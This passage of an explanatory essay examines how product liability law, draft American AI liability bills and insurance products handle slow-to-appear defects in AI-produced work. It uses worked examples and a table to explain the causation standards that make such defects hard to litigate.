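- People must sue within three years of when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable.
- The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period.
- If an injury was slow to appear, the final limit is 25 years.

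If faulty software in a heating controller lets the pipes freeze in its sixth winter and floods a house, the owner can claim compensation. If this happens in the twelfth winter, it is too late to claim, unless somebody substantially modified the product in the meantime. But a person who develops an illness in the twelfth year because of a defective medical program may still be able to claim.

But makers can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Countries may remove this defence, in some cases only for particular products. Where it remains, it can exclude liability for some of the slowest failures, those that nobody knew how to look for. Countries may set up a compensation scheme for cases where the maker is insolvent, but the directive does not require one. Nor does it make insurance compulsory,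 as French building law does.

The narrow definition of damage matters most for work whose quality becomes clear only later. It covers death, injury, harm to property and loss of data, but excludes property and data used only for work. Only individuals can claim, not companies. A business whose AI-written program becomes too expensive to change has no claim under these rules, and neither does a saver whose chatbot recommended a poor pension. A product must also be unsafe to count as defective, and it does not become defective just because a better one exists.

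Other laws can cover such losses. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the case for a new proposal.

### American proposals

In the United States, the draft SAFE AI Act would set federal safety requirements for the most advanced models. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Its sponsors released the draft text on 2 December 2026, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the Act as a minimum that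 states could exceed.

The clause seems aimed at cases like an agent breaking into another company's computers. The victim may discover such an attack late, but can often trace it through computer records. A customer who received bad advice is not a third party in the ordinary sense, and the developer intended the model to give advice. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that another draft bill, the CLAIM Act, would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

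The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has written a model state law that would hold developers of the most advanced models strictly liable, meaning liable even if they were not careless. It allows six years to sue after the injury is discovered, twice as long as the European rule, and bans waivers of liability. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability might not work, could discourage open-source development, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses.

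### Insurance and guarantees for AI agents

Some insurers already cover poor performance by AI systems. The reinsurer Munich Re has backed AI suppliers' performance guarantees since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian firm Armilla introduced a policy, underwritten at Lloyd's of London, that could pay out if a chatbot's accuracy fell, for example from 95% to 85%. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched the same year, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, obtained cover this way in early 2026.

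Other insurers are more cautious. In late 2025 several large ones, including AIG and WR Berkley, asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. One reason for caution is that a single faulty model can harm thousands of customers at once. An insurer of 1,000 separate builders, each with a 5% chance of a serious defect, can expect about 50 claims. If 1,000 businesses all use the same model, with a 5% chance of a serious defect, the insurer will probably receive no claims but could receive 1,000.

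Insurers also need data on past losses to set prices, but evidence of a model's slow-to-appear faults may arrive only after the developer has replaced the model. A drop in accuracy from 95% to 85% is much easier to insure, because anyone who has the correct answers can measure it within days.

Guarantees and prices based on results can also miss defects that appear after the result is judged. Intercom charges for each conversation that its customer service agent, Fin, resolves. A conversation can count as resolved if the customer leaves without asking for more help. If Fin gives a customer the wrong refund rule and the customer discovers the mistake a month later, the conversation may already have been counted as resolved.

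### Traceable defects and mediocre advice

Courts in Britain and America usually require a claimant to show that bad work more likely than not caused the loss. Suppose good work fails at rate g and bad work at a higher rate b, and that bad work never prevents a failure. The share of bad work's failures that good work would have avoided is

(b − g) / b

The table applies this to the warranty example and to figures from earlier sections.

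| Work | Failure rate, good | Failure rate, bad | Share due to the bad work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product in the warranty example | 5% | 25% | 80% |
| Heart drugs, deaths on placebo and on the drugs | 3.0% | 7.7% | 61% |
| Retirement plan | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Strategic decision | 40% | 60% | 33% |
| Slightly worse advice | 48% | 50% | 4% |

A claimant whose only evidence was these rates could win only the first two cases, and would have needed the results of a large trial to win the second. Evidence about the particular case can change the claimant's chances. An investigator who finds water entering at a badly sealed joint does not need failure rates, and a programmer may be able to tell from a program's logs which function returned the empty date. Liability therefore suits buried pipes, foundations and software faults that cause identifiable damage. It is much harder to sue over code that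 only makes every later change slower, because nobody can identify the hours it wasted.

A client can still sue over a mistake that another professional could have found immediately, such as ignoring a patient's allergy, but such lawsuits do little to reveal hidden quality. A careful strategy can turn out badly without any such mistake, and American courts generally refuse to second-guess directors who decided honestly and on reasonable information.

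If a guarantee paid for any bad outcome, no one would have to prove the cause, but the guarantee would be a poor signal of how good the advice was. With the figures in the last row, an adviser who promised $1,000 to every client whose plan failed would pay an average of $480 per client if the advice was good and $500 if it was slightly worse. The difference is $20, compared with $200 for the product, and could easily disappear if a few clients stopped following the plan.
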